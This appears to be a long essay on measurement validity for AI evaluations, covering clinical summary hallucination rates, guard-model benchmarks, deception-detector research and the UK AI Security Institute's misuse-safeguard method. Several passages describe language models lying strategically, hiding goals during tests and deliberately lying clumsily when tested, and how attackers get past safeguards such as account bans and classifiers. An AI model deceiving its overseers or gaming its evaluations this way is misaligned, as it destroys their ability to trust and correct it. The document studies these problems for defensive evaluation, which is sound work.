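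In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to check a test when there is no agreed standard to compare it with. They proposed writing down a theory of how the trait being measured relates to other traits and to things people can observe, which they called a nomological network, and then testing its predictions. A theory of severe hallucinations might predict that they lead to more wrong prescriptions than minor ones do. If they don't, the classification, the theory or the study is flawed, and researchers have to find out which.

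*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies the approach to language models. For example, models' reasoning scores should correlate with their working memory scores but not with their social intelligence scores. The approach is only as good as the theory behind it, and there is hardly any theory yet for "severe".

Samuel Messick's chapter *Validity* (1989) treated the different kinds of validity evidence as parts of a single concept. He defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take based on it. A test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The two main faults he described are that a test may leave out part of the concept it is meant to measure, and that its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to that concept. He also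 treated the consequences of a test's use as evidence about its validity, especially when one of those faults causes harm.

Michael Kane turned this into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he asks whoever makes a claim to set out every inference between the observation and the decision, and to defend the doubtful ones. For Pieces, the inferences would be roughly these:

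- Scoring: the reviewers found the errors in the summaries they checked and classified them correctly.
- Generalisation: the checked summaries represent all the summaries.
- Extrapolation: the errors classed as severe are the ones that harm patients.
- Decision: at this rate, staff may rely on a summary without reading the full record.

A sample of 300,000 summaries helps only with generalisation. A hospital could accept the sample and still reject the other three inferences.

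Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden object that such accounts confuse validity with the work of gathering evidence for it. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they offer a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid because changes in temperature move the mercury. On this view, correlations don't make a test valid, and the consequences of using it don't affect its validity.

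Their definition is hard to apply to "severe". Whether a wrong dose is severe depends on the drug, the patient and whether a nurse notices, so there may be no single attribute for a rating to detect. A severity rating may be closer to a triage rule, which can be useful without measuring any one thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another. Kane's procedure suits a buyer better, because a hospital has to decide how far to trust the summaries whether or not severity is a real attribute.

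Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this theory into computing with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Software often uses recorded data, such as arrests, to estimate things that nobody can observe, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. But arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state the concept separately from the procedure for measuring it, so that others can question whether the procedure measures that concept.

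### Evidence for the word "severe"

Content evidence concerns whether a measure covers the whole concept. A hallucination rate counts only false statements, so leaving a patient's penicillin allergy out of a summary doesn't raise it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found both hallucinations and omissions of relevant information in summaries that older OpenAI models wrote for 100 emergency visits, although individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

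*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, reports 19 hallucinations and one omission. The researchers classed the omission and 10 of the hallucinations as "major", meaning that they affected diagnosis or management. Only five of those 10 hallucinations were outright fabrications, so a vendor that counted only fabrications as severe would have missed the other five.

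Convergent evidence shows whether different measures of the same concept agree. Abridge, another clinical documentation company, calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. It has a separate "moderate" class for lower risks. If a summary wrongly said that a frail patient could walk unaided, the error could change how nurses manage the patient, so the Japanese researchers would probably call it major, while clinicians using Abridge's definition might call it moderate. To test Pieces' classification, physicians could rate the same few hundred errors under all three definitions. If the ratings differed widely, hospitals could not compare the companies' rates.

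Discriminant evidence shows that a measure isn't tracking something else. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, researchers scored the severity of errors separately from the general quality of the notes, which they rated on ten attributes such as clarity and usefulness. If the two scores always moved together, the severity score might mostly reflect how well the notes were written. Abridge's guidance treats an error as worse if it is hard to notice, so its severity classes partly measure how alert the reader is.

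The main discriminant problem for Pieces is that the reported rate depends on the second AI's sensitivity as well as on the quality of the summaries. If the second AI became less sensitive, physicians would see fewer severe errors and the rate would fall, even though the summaries had not improved. The company could check for this by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the second AI flags.

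Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people act on the figure. Nurses who read "less than 1 per 100,000" may stop checking summaries against the record and miss errors they would otherwise have caught, which then affect patients' care. The agreement addresses this by requiring Pieces to explain the risks and limitations of its products. Pieces guaranteed its hallucination rate by contract in 2023. Such a guarantee gives a company a reason to classify borderline errors as less than severe, so an outsider should do at least some of the classifying. There is no evidence that Pieces did this.

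### "Harmful" under different policies

A guard model's policy lists what the guard should flag, and "harmful" in a test result often means "against the policy". Suppose two vendors test their guards on the same 1,000 prompts. Under policy A, 100 of the prompts are harmful. Under policy B, those 100 are harmful, and so are another 100 prompts that ask for risky medical advice. Guard A flags 90 of the first 100, guard B flags 80 of each 100, and neither flags anything else.

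| | Sensitivity, policy A | Specificity, policy A | Sensitivity, policy B | Specificity, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 90 percent | 100 percent | 45 percent | 100 percent |
| Guard B | 80 percent | 91 percent | 80 percent | 100 percent |

Each vendor can truthfully advertise the sensitivity measured under its own policy, 90 percent for guard A and 80 percent for guard B. A hospital choosing from these figures would pick guard A to screen out risky medical advice, although guard B is far better for that purpose.

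With content evidence, the hospital could see which harms each test set includes and which it leaves out. Public test sets can have large gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 18,707 consumer health questions from six benchmarks, and found 73 that involved suicidal thoughts and 36 that involved self-harm. Only 14 of these came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with a chatbot. A system that handled all 14 correctly could still fail in up to 19 percent of similar cases.

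Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a profile of its contents, much as researchers report who enrolled in a clinical trial. They also point out that 5.5 percent of the questions are about managing chronic disease, while 39 percent of visits to doctors' offices are for chronic conditions. That comparison is less persuasive, because people may not ask a chatbot about the same things they see a doctor for.

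For convergent evidence, Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models in much the same order. But among benchmarks of "safety detection", such as the content-safety dataset Aegis, the correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative. Benchmarks of refusal and of bias showed the same pattern. The models were general-purpose, but guards also have to tell safe content from unsafe, so a guard that leads on one benchmark may do poorly on another.

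Desai and colleagues also tested whether one underlying trait could predict a model's answers to individual questions on a pair of benchmarks as well as two separate traits could. Using separate traits improved the AUROC by 0.012 for pairs that measured the same capability, such as reasoning, and by 0.032 for pairs that measured the same safety concept. Both gains are small but consistent with the rankings.

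Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. As Desai and colleagues say, a safety concept may have several dimensions, and what counts as safe can depend on the user and the setting. Differences in policy probably explain part of the weak agreement, though the study did not test for them.

The discriminant results are a clearer warning that two test results may agree about a guard because the same kind of judge scored both. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

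A benchmark can also measure the wrong concept. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. A model may wrongly answer "John" because of prejudice or because it reasons badly. By contrast, results on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, fitted that concept far more closely than they fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

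Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, like those in JailbreakBench, directly test whether a guard detects harm or only the subject. If it flags both requests in a pair, it is detecting the subject.

A strict policy on sexual content may stop a teenager from reading about contraception, and a loose policy on self-harm may leave someone in crisis without help. A single sensitivity figure does not show either of these harms.

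### How benchmark developers define their concepts

Many AI researchers publish benchmarks without showing that the benchmarks measure the intended concept. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

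| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept | 78.2 percent |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4 percent |
| Compared the benchmark with others of similar concepts | 35.2 percent |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2 percent |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 percent |

Bean and colleagues found that 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested, and they give "harmlessness" as an example. Some benchmarks had no definition, so this is about 37 percent of all the benchmarks, but they cite 47.8 percent as a share of benchmarks in their recommendations. They also report that 12.3 percent of the benchmarks used only convenience samples and "another 27.0%" used them in part, a total of 39.3 percent, but they later give the total as 27.0 percent.

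The percentages are also approximate because the two reviewers who independently read 46 of the articles agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524). Still, doubtful readings are unlikely to turn 16 percent into a majority.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. A developer should define the concept being measured, state what the definition excludes and measure the concept's parts separately. The benchmark should measure only that concept, so the developer should check, for example, whether a strict answer format lowers the scores. The tasks should represent the whole range of the concept, and a developer who reuses old data should report its limitations. The other four recommendations cover contamination, statistical comparison, error analysis and an explicit case for the benchmark's validity.

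Much of this applies to a hallucination rate. Pieces would have to define "severe", disclose that the rate excludes omissions, and report the sensitivity of its second AI separately.

### When a disclosed definition is enough

A vendor could reply that it needs none of this theory because its published classification fully defines "severe." The rate would then be a fact about that classification, and customers could decide whether they care about it. Pieces took a similar position when it said the agreement concerned only its reporting of rates within its own system. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued more generally in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it.

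The reply is often right. If a vendor reports how often its summaries name a drug that isn't in the record, two reviewers will nearly always agree on whether a given summary does so, and a hospital pharmacist can use the rate directly. Hospitals that waited for an agreed theory of severity would have no figures until then. The Texas agreement takes a similar approach, requiring Pieces to disclose its definition but not prescribing one.

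Disclosure fails when readers go by the ordinary meaning of a word instead of the vendor's definition. Orrick and The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* both left out the word "severe" when they described Pieces' claim as an error rate of less than 1 per 100,000. A count of all errors can be far higher than a count of severe ones. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* describes a study of 50 medical notes in which 21 of the summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o contained incorrect information. GPT-4o is an old model and a different product, so this doesn't contradict Pieces' figure.

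A definition can also be circular. If a vendor defined a severe hallucination as one that its own AI flags and its own physician confirms, any error the AI missed would not count as severe. No outside evidence could then show the rate to be wrong. The vendor might get the same rate each time it repeated the measurement, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while consistently missing part of the concept.

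Disclosing the definition also isn't enough when the buyer's decision depends on something the definition leaves out. A hospital that wants nurses to stop reading full records needs to know how often the tool omits information, which an accurate rate of invented drugs doesn't measure. Similarly, the claim that a guard "flags 90 percent of prompts that break policy A" is useful to a buyer who has read policy A and wants to enforce it. To advertise that the guard "blocks 90 percent of harmful prompts", the vendor also needs evidence that policy A covers what its customers would call harmful.

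## Deception detectors and the missing reference standard

A deception detector is a classifier that uses a language model's text or internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) to flag when the model states something it does not believe. To score one, a tester has to know what the model believed. No record contains that, whereas a hospital that doubts a vendor's definition of "severe" can at least compare a summary with the patient's record.

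Developers want deception detectors because a model with unwanted goals might hide them by behaving well during tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet show that a detector would catch such a model, because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something.

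### How researchers label lies

Many detectors are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Several later studies build on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Those researchers gave a model the same factual statement after a prompt to be honest and after a prompt to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. The label records only which prompt the researchers used, and the model didn't choose to lie, because they supplied the statement too.

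Other studies also check what the model knows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a public collection called Liars' Bench, in which a reply counts as an instructed lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact three times without that pressure. A consistent answer counts as the model's belief, and the model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, compared answers in much the same way and then had GPT-5 review the labels, which changed about a quarter of them.

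In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 test models to act on a secret and deny it. One model has learned that its user is a woman. When she asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it uses the feminine verb form, but when she asks whether it knows her gender, it says it has no information. Cooney and colleagues discarded training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. For honest examples, they used answers about things the model isn't hiding, such as the user's age.

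In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) labelled the replies of instructed models according to the prompt, and used GPT-4.1 Mini to label the replies of a model that had only an incentive to deceive.

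The table gives an easier and a harder test from each study. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 0.5, as it does on AUROC.

| Study | Measure | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | AUROC | 0.984, model told to lie | 0.374, known facts in MASK |
| Cooney and colleagues, three detectors | Balanced accuracy | 0.81–0.85, prompted lies | 0.50–0.65, trained lies |
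| Hopkins and colleagues | AUROC | 0.95, lie types used in training | 0.70–0.75, new lie types |
| Luikham, probes trained on instructed lies | Balanced accuracy | 1.00, instructed lies | 0.89, spontaneous lies |
| Von Klinski and colleagues, a probe by Cooney and colleagues | AUROC | 0.90, true and false answers under different prompts | 0.33, both under the character's prompt |

One likely reason for the drops is that detectors learn something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with sums. They told a model to put its answer in square brackets, then gave it either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. These probes mostly ranked the wrong answer as more truthful because they were tracking obedience to the instruction. A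 new probe, whose training data included cases where obedience required a false answer, scored 1.00 on this test and 0.976 on the harder test in the table.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive sessions at a 2 percent false-positive rate and 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate. The false-positive rate is per turn and the detection rate is per session, so the false-alarm rate for a whole session is higher. If errors on different turns were independent, a harmless session of 20 turns would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the 2 percent setting. The probe also used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts from Gemini, so it had no access to whatever Gemini believed.

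The threshold can be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies with a 1 percent false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores whole replies. After they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-play test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

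### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Even a correct threshold doesn't help if the same label covers different behaviours. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and Smith and colleagues suspect that much apparent deception by models is also unplanned. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has a conditioned response rather than a plan for what Alice should believe. To show that a deception is strategic, researchers would have to change what the other party seems to know and see whether the model adapts.

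Role-play is harder to classify. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the denial as a scene, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. This counts as a lie under MASK's rule, but Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, and an actor who speaks the same lines isn't deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher.

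A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even after being told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake.

Researchers disagree on how to label such cases. Von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies because they can mislead users whatever the cause. Natarajan and colleagues treat alarms on harmless role-play as errors. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. A detector that flags every model playing a flat-earther would be excellent by the first standard and poor by the other two.

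Some evidence suggests that instructed and spontaneous deception differ inside the model. Luikham calculated the direction in a model's activations that separates deceptive from honest replies, once for each kind of deception. The two directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means the same direction and chance gives about 0.01. Behaviour also differed in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9 percent of low-trust cases when given only an incentive and in 88 percent when given instructions that included a deceptive role and worked examples.

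Asking a model whether it is being deceptive doesn't settle the question. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions. A model's behaviour is better evidence, but only if we know something about its goals. Smith and colleagues point out that an observer who knows what an animal wants can infer what it believes from what it does. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, so several combinations of the two can explain the same reply.

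### What faulty labels do to a score

Medical researchers call this an imperfect reference standard. Suppose a test set has 1,000 replies, of which 100 are lies, and a labelling method with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The method correctly labels 90 of the lies and wrongly labels 45 honest replies as lies. A perfect detector would get this table:

| | Labelled lie | Labelled honest |
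|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 90 | 10 |
| Detector passes | 45 | 855 |

The detector flags all 100 lies and nothing else, but its apparent sensitivity is 90 / 135, or 66.7 percent, because a third of the replies labelled as lies are honest. Its apparent specificity is 98.8 percent. If half of the replies were lies, the same labelling error rates would give it an apparent sensitivity of 94.7 percent, so labelling errors lower apparent sensitivity most when lies are rare.

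Faulty labels can also make a detector look too good. Suppose a detector has a true sensitivity of 80 percent and a true specificity of 95 percent. Its errors may be unrelated to the errors in the labels, or the two may overlap as much as possible. With maximum overlap, the detector misses every lie the labels miss, and its false alarms fall on the same 45 honest replies that the labels wrongly mark as lies.

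| Detector | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 66.7 percent | 98.8 percent |
| 80/95, unrelated errors | 55.0 percent | 94.1 percent |
| 80/95, shared errors | 92.6 percent | 100 percent |

When the flawed detector shares errors with the labels, it scores better than the perfect one on both measures, so a leaderboard built on these labels would rank them in the wrong order.

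Error rates this high are realistic. One part of Liars' Bench asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and counts a wrong answer under pressure as a lie. Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key using a model with no safety training against such questions. Its answers differed from the key for 34 percent of the replies labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. If the labels were wrong in all of these cases, a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 66 percent and a specificity of 87 percent. The model also makes mistakes, so the real effect is uncertain.

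### Corrections and their assumptions

If a tester knows how often the labels are wrong, the true prevalence is easy to recover. The share of replies labelled as lies is made up of correctly labelled lies and mislabelled honest replies:

Labelled share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978:

Prevalence = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

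In the example, the labelled share is 13.5 percent, and (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10, the true figure. The correction gives the number of lies but doesn't identify them. It also assumes that the labelling method has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new material as on the material used to measure them, which spectrum bias makes doubtful.

A similar formula corrects a detector's sensitivity:

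Sensitivity = (share both flagged and labelled − (1 − label specificity) × share flagged) / (labelled share + label specificity − 1)

For the perfect detector, this gives a sensitivity of (0.09 − 0.05 × 0.10) / 0.085 = 100 percent. But such methods require conditional independence, according to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. Among actual lies, the detector must be no more likely to miss those that the labels miss than those they catch. Among honest replies, it must be no more likely to raise a false alarm on those that the labels wrongly mark as lies. For the detector with shared errors, the formula gives a sensitivity of 140 percent. The tester can see that this is impossible, but a smaller overlap in errors would produce a wrong number that looks believable.

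Latent class models can estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a reference of known accuracy. They treat the truth as an unobserved variable with two values, and base their estimates on how often the tests' results agree. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of the patterns add up to one, so only seven of them are independent. If the tests err independently, there are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. With two tests there are five unknowns and only three independent shares, which are too few to estimate them all.

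When tests share errors, there are more unknowns, and data from three tests no longer determine how accurate each test is. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* avoids this problem in a bowel cancer example by assuming, among other things, that a recorded cancer diagnosis is never a false positive. There is no equally safe assumption for lies. Different assumptions about shared errors can lead to inconsistent accuracy estimates, according to an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* on tests for campylobacter, a gut infection.

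*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out that the tests must also all respond to the same underlying condition. Three probes that all track obedience would agree closely with one another. A latent class model would sort the replies into obedient and disobedient ones and estimate that all three probes were accurate, and a careless reader would mistake the two classes for honest replies and lies.

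### Language models as judges

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as a judge to supply labels. The judge is another imperfect reference standard. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's results. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample that people have also labelled. For example, if a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity labels 30 percent of replies as lies, the corrected estimate is zero, because this judge would label 30 percent as lies even if none were. Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points would require about 200 human-labelled examples in this case, even with unlimited replies labelled by the judge.

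The method is unreliable with too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a judge's specificity for one product catalogue from three items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction is also unstable for a weak judge, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a tester who reuses one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge has the same error rates on all of them.

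Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, which is a more basic problem for detecting deception. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether a summary mentions a penicillin allergy. But people who read a transcript can't observe the model's belief either, so the corrected figure estimates how people would have labeled the transcripts, and those labels may be wrong.

Agreement figures are also easy to overrate. Like accuracy, agreement can be high for a judge that calls everything honest if lies are rare. *The MASK Benchmark* reports 86.4 percent agreement between its automated and manual labels. Luikham labelled 120 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 85 percent for fabrication and 82 percent for omission. Hopkins and colleagues report 100 percent agreement between GPT-5 and a human on sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, but they used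 only ten examples and one annotator. With ten out of ten, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26 percent. Their table gives another judge 78.3 percent agreement on ten examples, which is impossible, so some of the sample sizes must be wrong.

Errors that a judge shares with the detector are more serious, as the inflated scores in the example show. They are likely when the detector learns from the judge's labels, or when both are language models that react to the same suspicious wording. Smith and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a judge tested as a detector against its own labels would score 100 percent. A shared vendor is a reason to check for bias, but doesn't prove it. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* came from the same company as one of the four tested models, but its net error was almost the same on that model as on the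 others.

The STARD checklist already includes describing the reference standard and who was blinded to what. For a deception detector, a report should name the labeller, including the version of any model, because labellers can disagree widely. GPT-5 agreed with Hopkins and colleagues' annotator on 70 percent of explanations that conceal the real reason for an answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 30 percent.

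The report should also print the labeller's instructions in full, because two labellers can each follow their instructions and still label the same reply differently. In one MASK example, an AI assistant that works for a church admits to a visitor that staff know about rodents, then invents reassuring details. MASK's rule marks the reply as honest because it checks only the claim about whether staff knew. Smith and colleagues asked a judge about the whole transcript, and the judge called the reply a lie.

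The people who check a judge should also be blinded to its verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreement. The results of the human check should be reported in a two-by-two table, because a single agreement figure doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct for the judge's errors. Disputed cases should stay in the data, and the detector's score should be calculated twice, once counting them all as lies and once counting them all as honest. If the two scores are far apart, the labels are too uncertain to support a precise claim.

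### What constructed lies can test

Researchers can't wait for a dangerous model to deceive someone before they test a detector. Constructed lies also let them control the cause and change one thing at a time. The test with square brackets exposed a fault in most of the earlier probes without anyone having to settle what a model believes about sums. Some of what probes learn also carries over to spontaneous lies, where Luikham's probes trained on instructed lies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89. Those probes did no better than chance at telling fabrication from omission.

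A detector may not need to detect belief. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. To test the weak hope, a tester can label what a model did, such as whether it pursued a hidden goal, and check whether the detector helped to catch that behaviour. Smith and colleagues suggest another test, which needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally matched players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the detector. If that player wins more than half the time, this would suggest that the detector works, provided it hasn't simply learned to recognise which role tends to lie.

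The strong hope is much further from being fulfilled. The best of the three detectors in the table scored 0.65 on trained lies. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 65 percent, a pass would lower the probability of a lie only from 10 percent to 5.6 percent. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored higher, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected test models whose beliefs show up in their written reasoning.

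They regard this circularity as a general problem. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers must first detect the lie by some other method, so the test set contains only lies that some method can detect. This is spectrum bias again, and a larger sample of the same kind won't remove it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models whose censorship was not designed as an experiment. Their behaviour is more natural, but researchers still have to establish what knowledge the models contain.

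Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple lies also catch strategic ones. They don't claim that the detectors will fail. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might recognise the test and lie clumsily during it, while saving its subtler lies for later. The measured sensitivity would then be too high even if every label in the test were correct.

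## The UK AI Security Institute's method for stating a threat model

Most attackers of safety tools today are humans rather than models gaming their own tests, and they differ greatly in skill, money and patience. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published a method for stating which attackers a tool is meant to stop. The method covers misuse safeguards, which are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system.

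### The five steps

The AI Security Institute's process starts with a requirement for the safeguards. The developer takes a rule for users, such as "users are not allowed to carry out cyber attacks with the model", and requires the safeguards to prevent users from breaking it.

The Institute also asks for threat actors and assumptions, which do most to make the requirement testable. Without them, the requirement covers every user and any amount of effort, so a single success by anyone would violate it. A testable requirement specifies the harm, the actor and the actor's access. An invented example is "A person with no training in chemistry, an ordinary account and one month to spend must not be able to get working instructions for a chemical weapon." The same safeguards may fail if that person has a year instead of a month.

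In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards. System safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks replies, apply to people who already have access. Access safeguards, such as account bans, deny people access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The process leaves out protection against model theft, so a claim based on it doesn't cover an attacker who steals the model and runs it without safeguards.

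The third step is to document evidence. The Institute accepts red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards under test conditions, and lets developers red-team the whole system or single components. It also accepts automated attacks and static tests on existing datasets. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.

In the second-to-last step, the developer plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release. In the last step, the developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it, then shares it with outside reviewers.

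A template that accompanies the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* turns the steps into questions for a developer to answer. The template is voluntary, and the Institute calls it lightweight. The process has no pass mark, so two developers, one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones, could fill in the template equally well and each decide that its own evidence was sufficient.

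### Testing components separately

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a method for linking test results to a level of risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a hypothetical developer. They build a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and measure safeguards by the time an attacker must spend getting past them.

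The institute defines the attacker as a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered, and a red team tries to get answers from the model with safeguards. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the tester got answered after a given number of hours.

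Account bans are tested separately because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be erratic. In the main test, nobody loses an account. Testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds hours to their time. A second team estimates how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for methods the team can't legally try.

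The developer can also test separately how much its patching slows testers down. When jailbreaks are rare, it can measure this more reliably by making several variants of one that worked and giving them to different testers.

The quality of the estimate depends on the testers. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices and know at least as much about the safeguards. The developer should pay the testers well for success, and none of them should own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer to see the model released.

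### A worked example

The hours go into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds:

Risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Uplift = risk with the guarded assistant − risk with no assistant

The chance of success depends on how long an attempt lasts. Safeguards stretch the attempt, so the attacker needs more time to make the same progress:

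Chance with safeguards after (working time + evasion time) = chance without safeguards after working time

(The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant. This must be a slip, because a guarded assistant could then never add any risk.)

The numbers in this example are invented. The red team needs three hours to get each request answered. The safeguards ban an account after every five answers, and a new account takes ten hours to obtain, which adds two hours per answer. The attacker needs eight answers for each 40-hour week of work, so evading the safeguards adds 40 hours to each of those weeks. In 20 weeks, the attacker therefore makes as much progress as they would in ten weeks with an assistant that had no safeguards.

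Suppose the chance of success with an unguarded assistant is 1 percent after five weeks and then rises as in the fourth column.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 60 percent | 0 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| 20 weeks | 30 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 40 weeks | 10 percent | 4 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |
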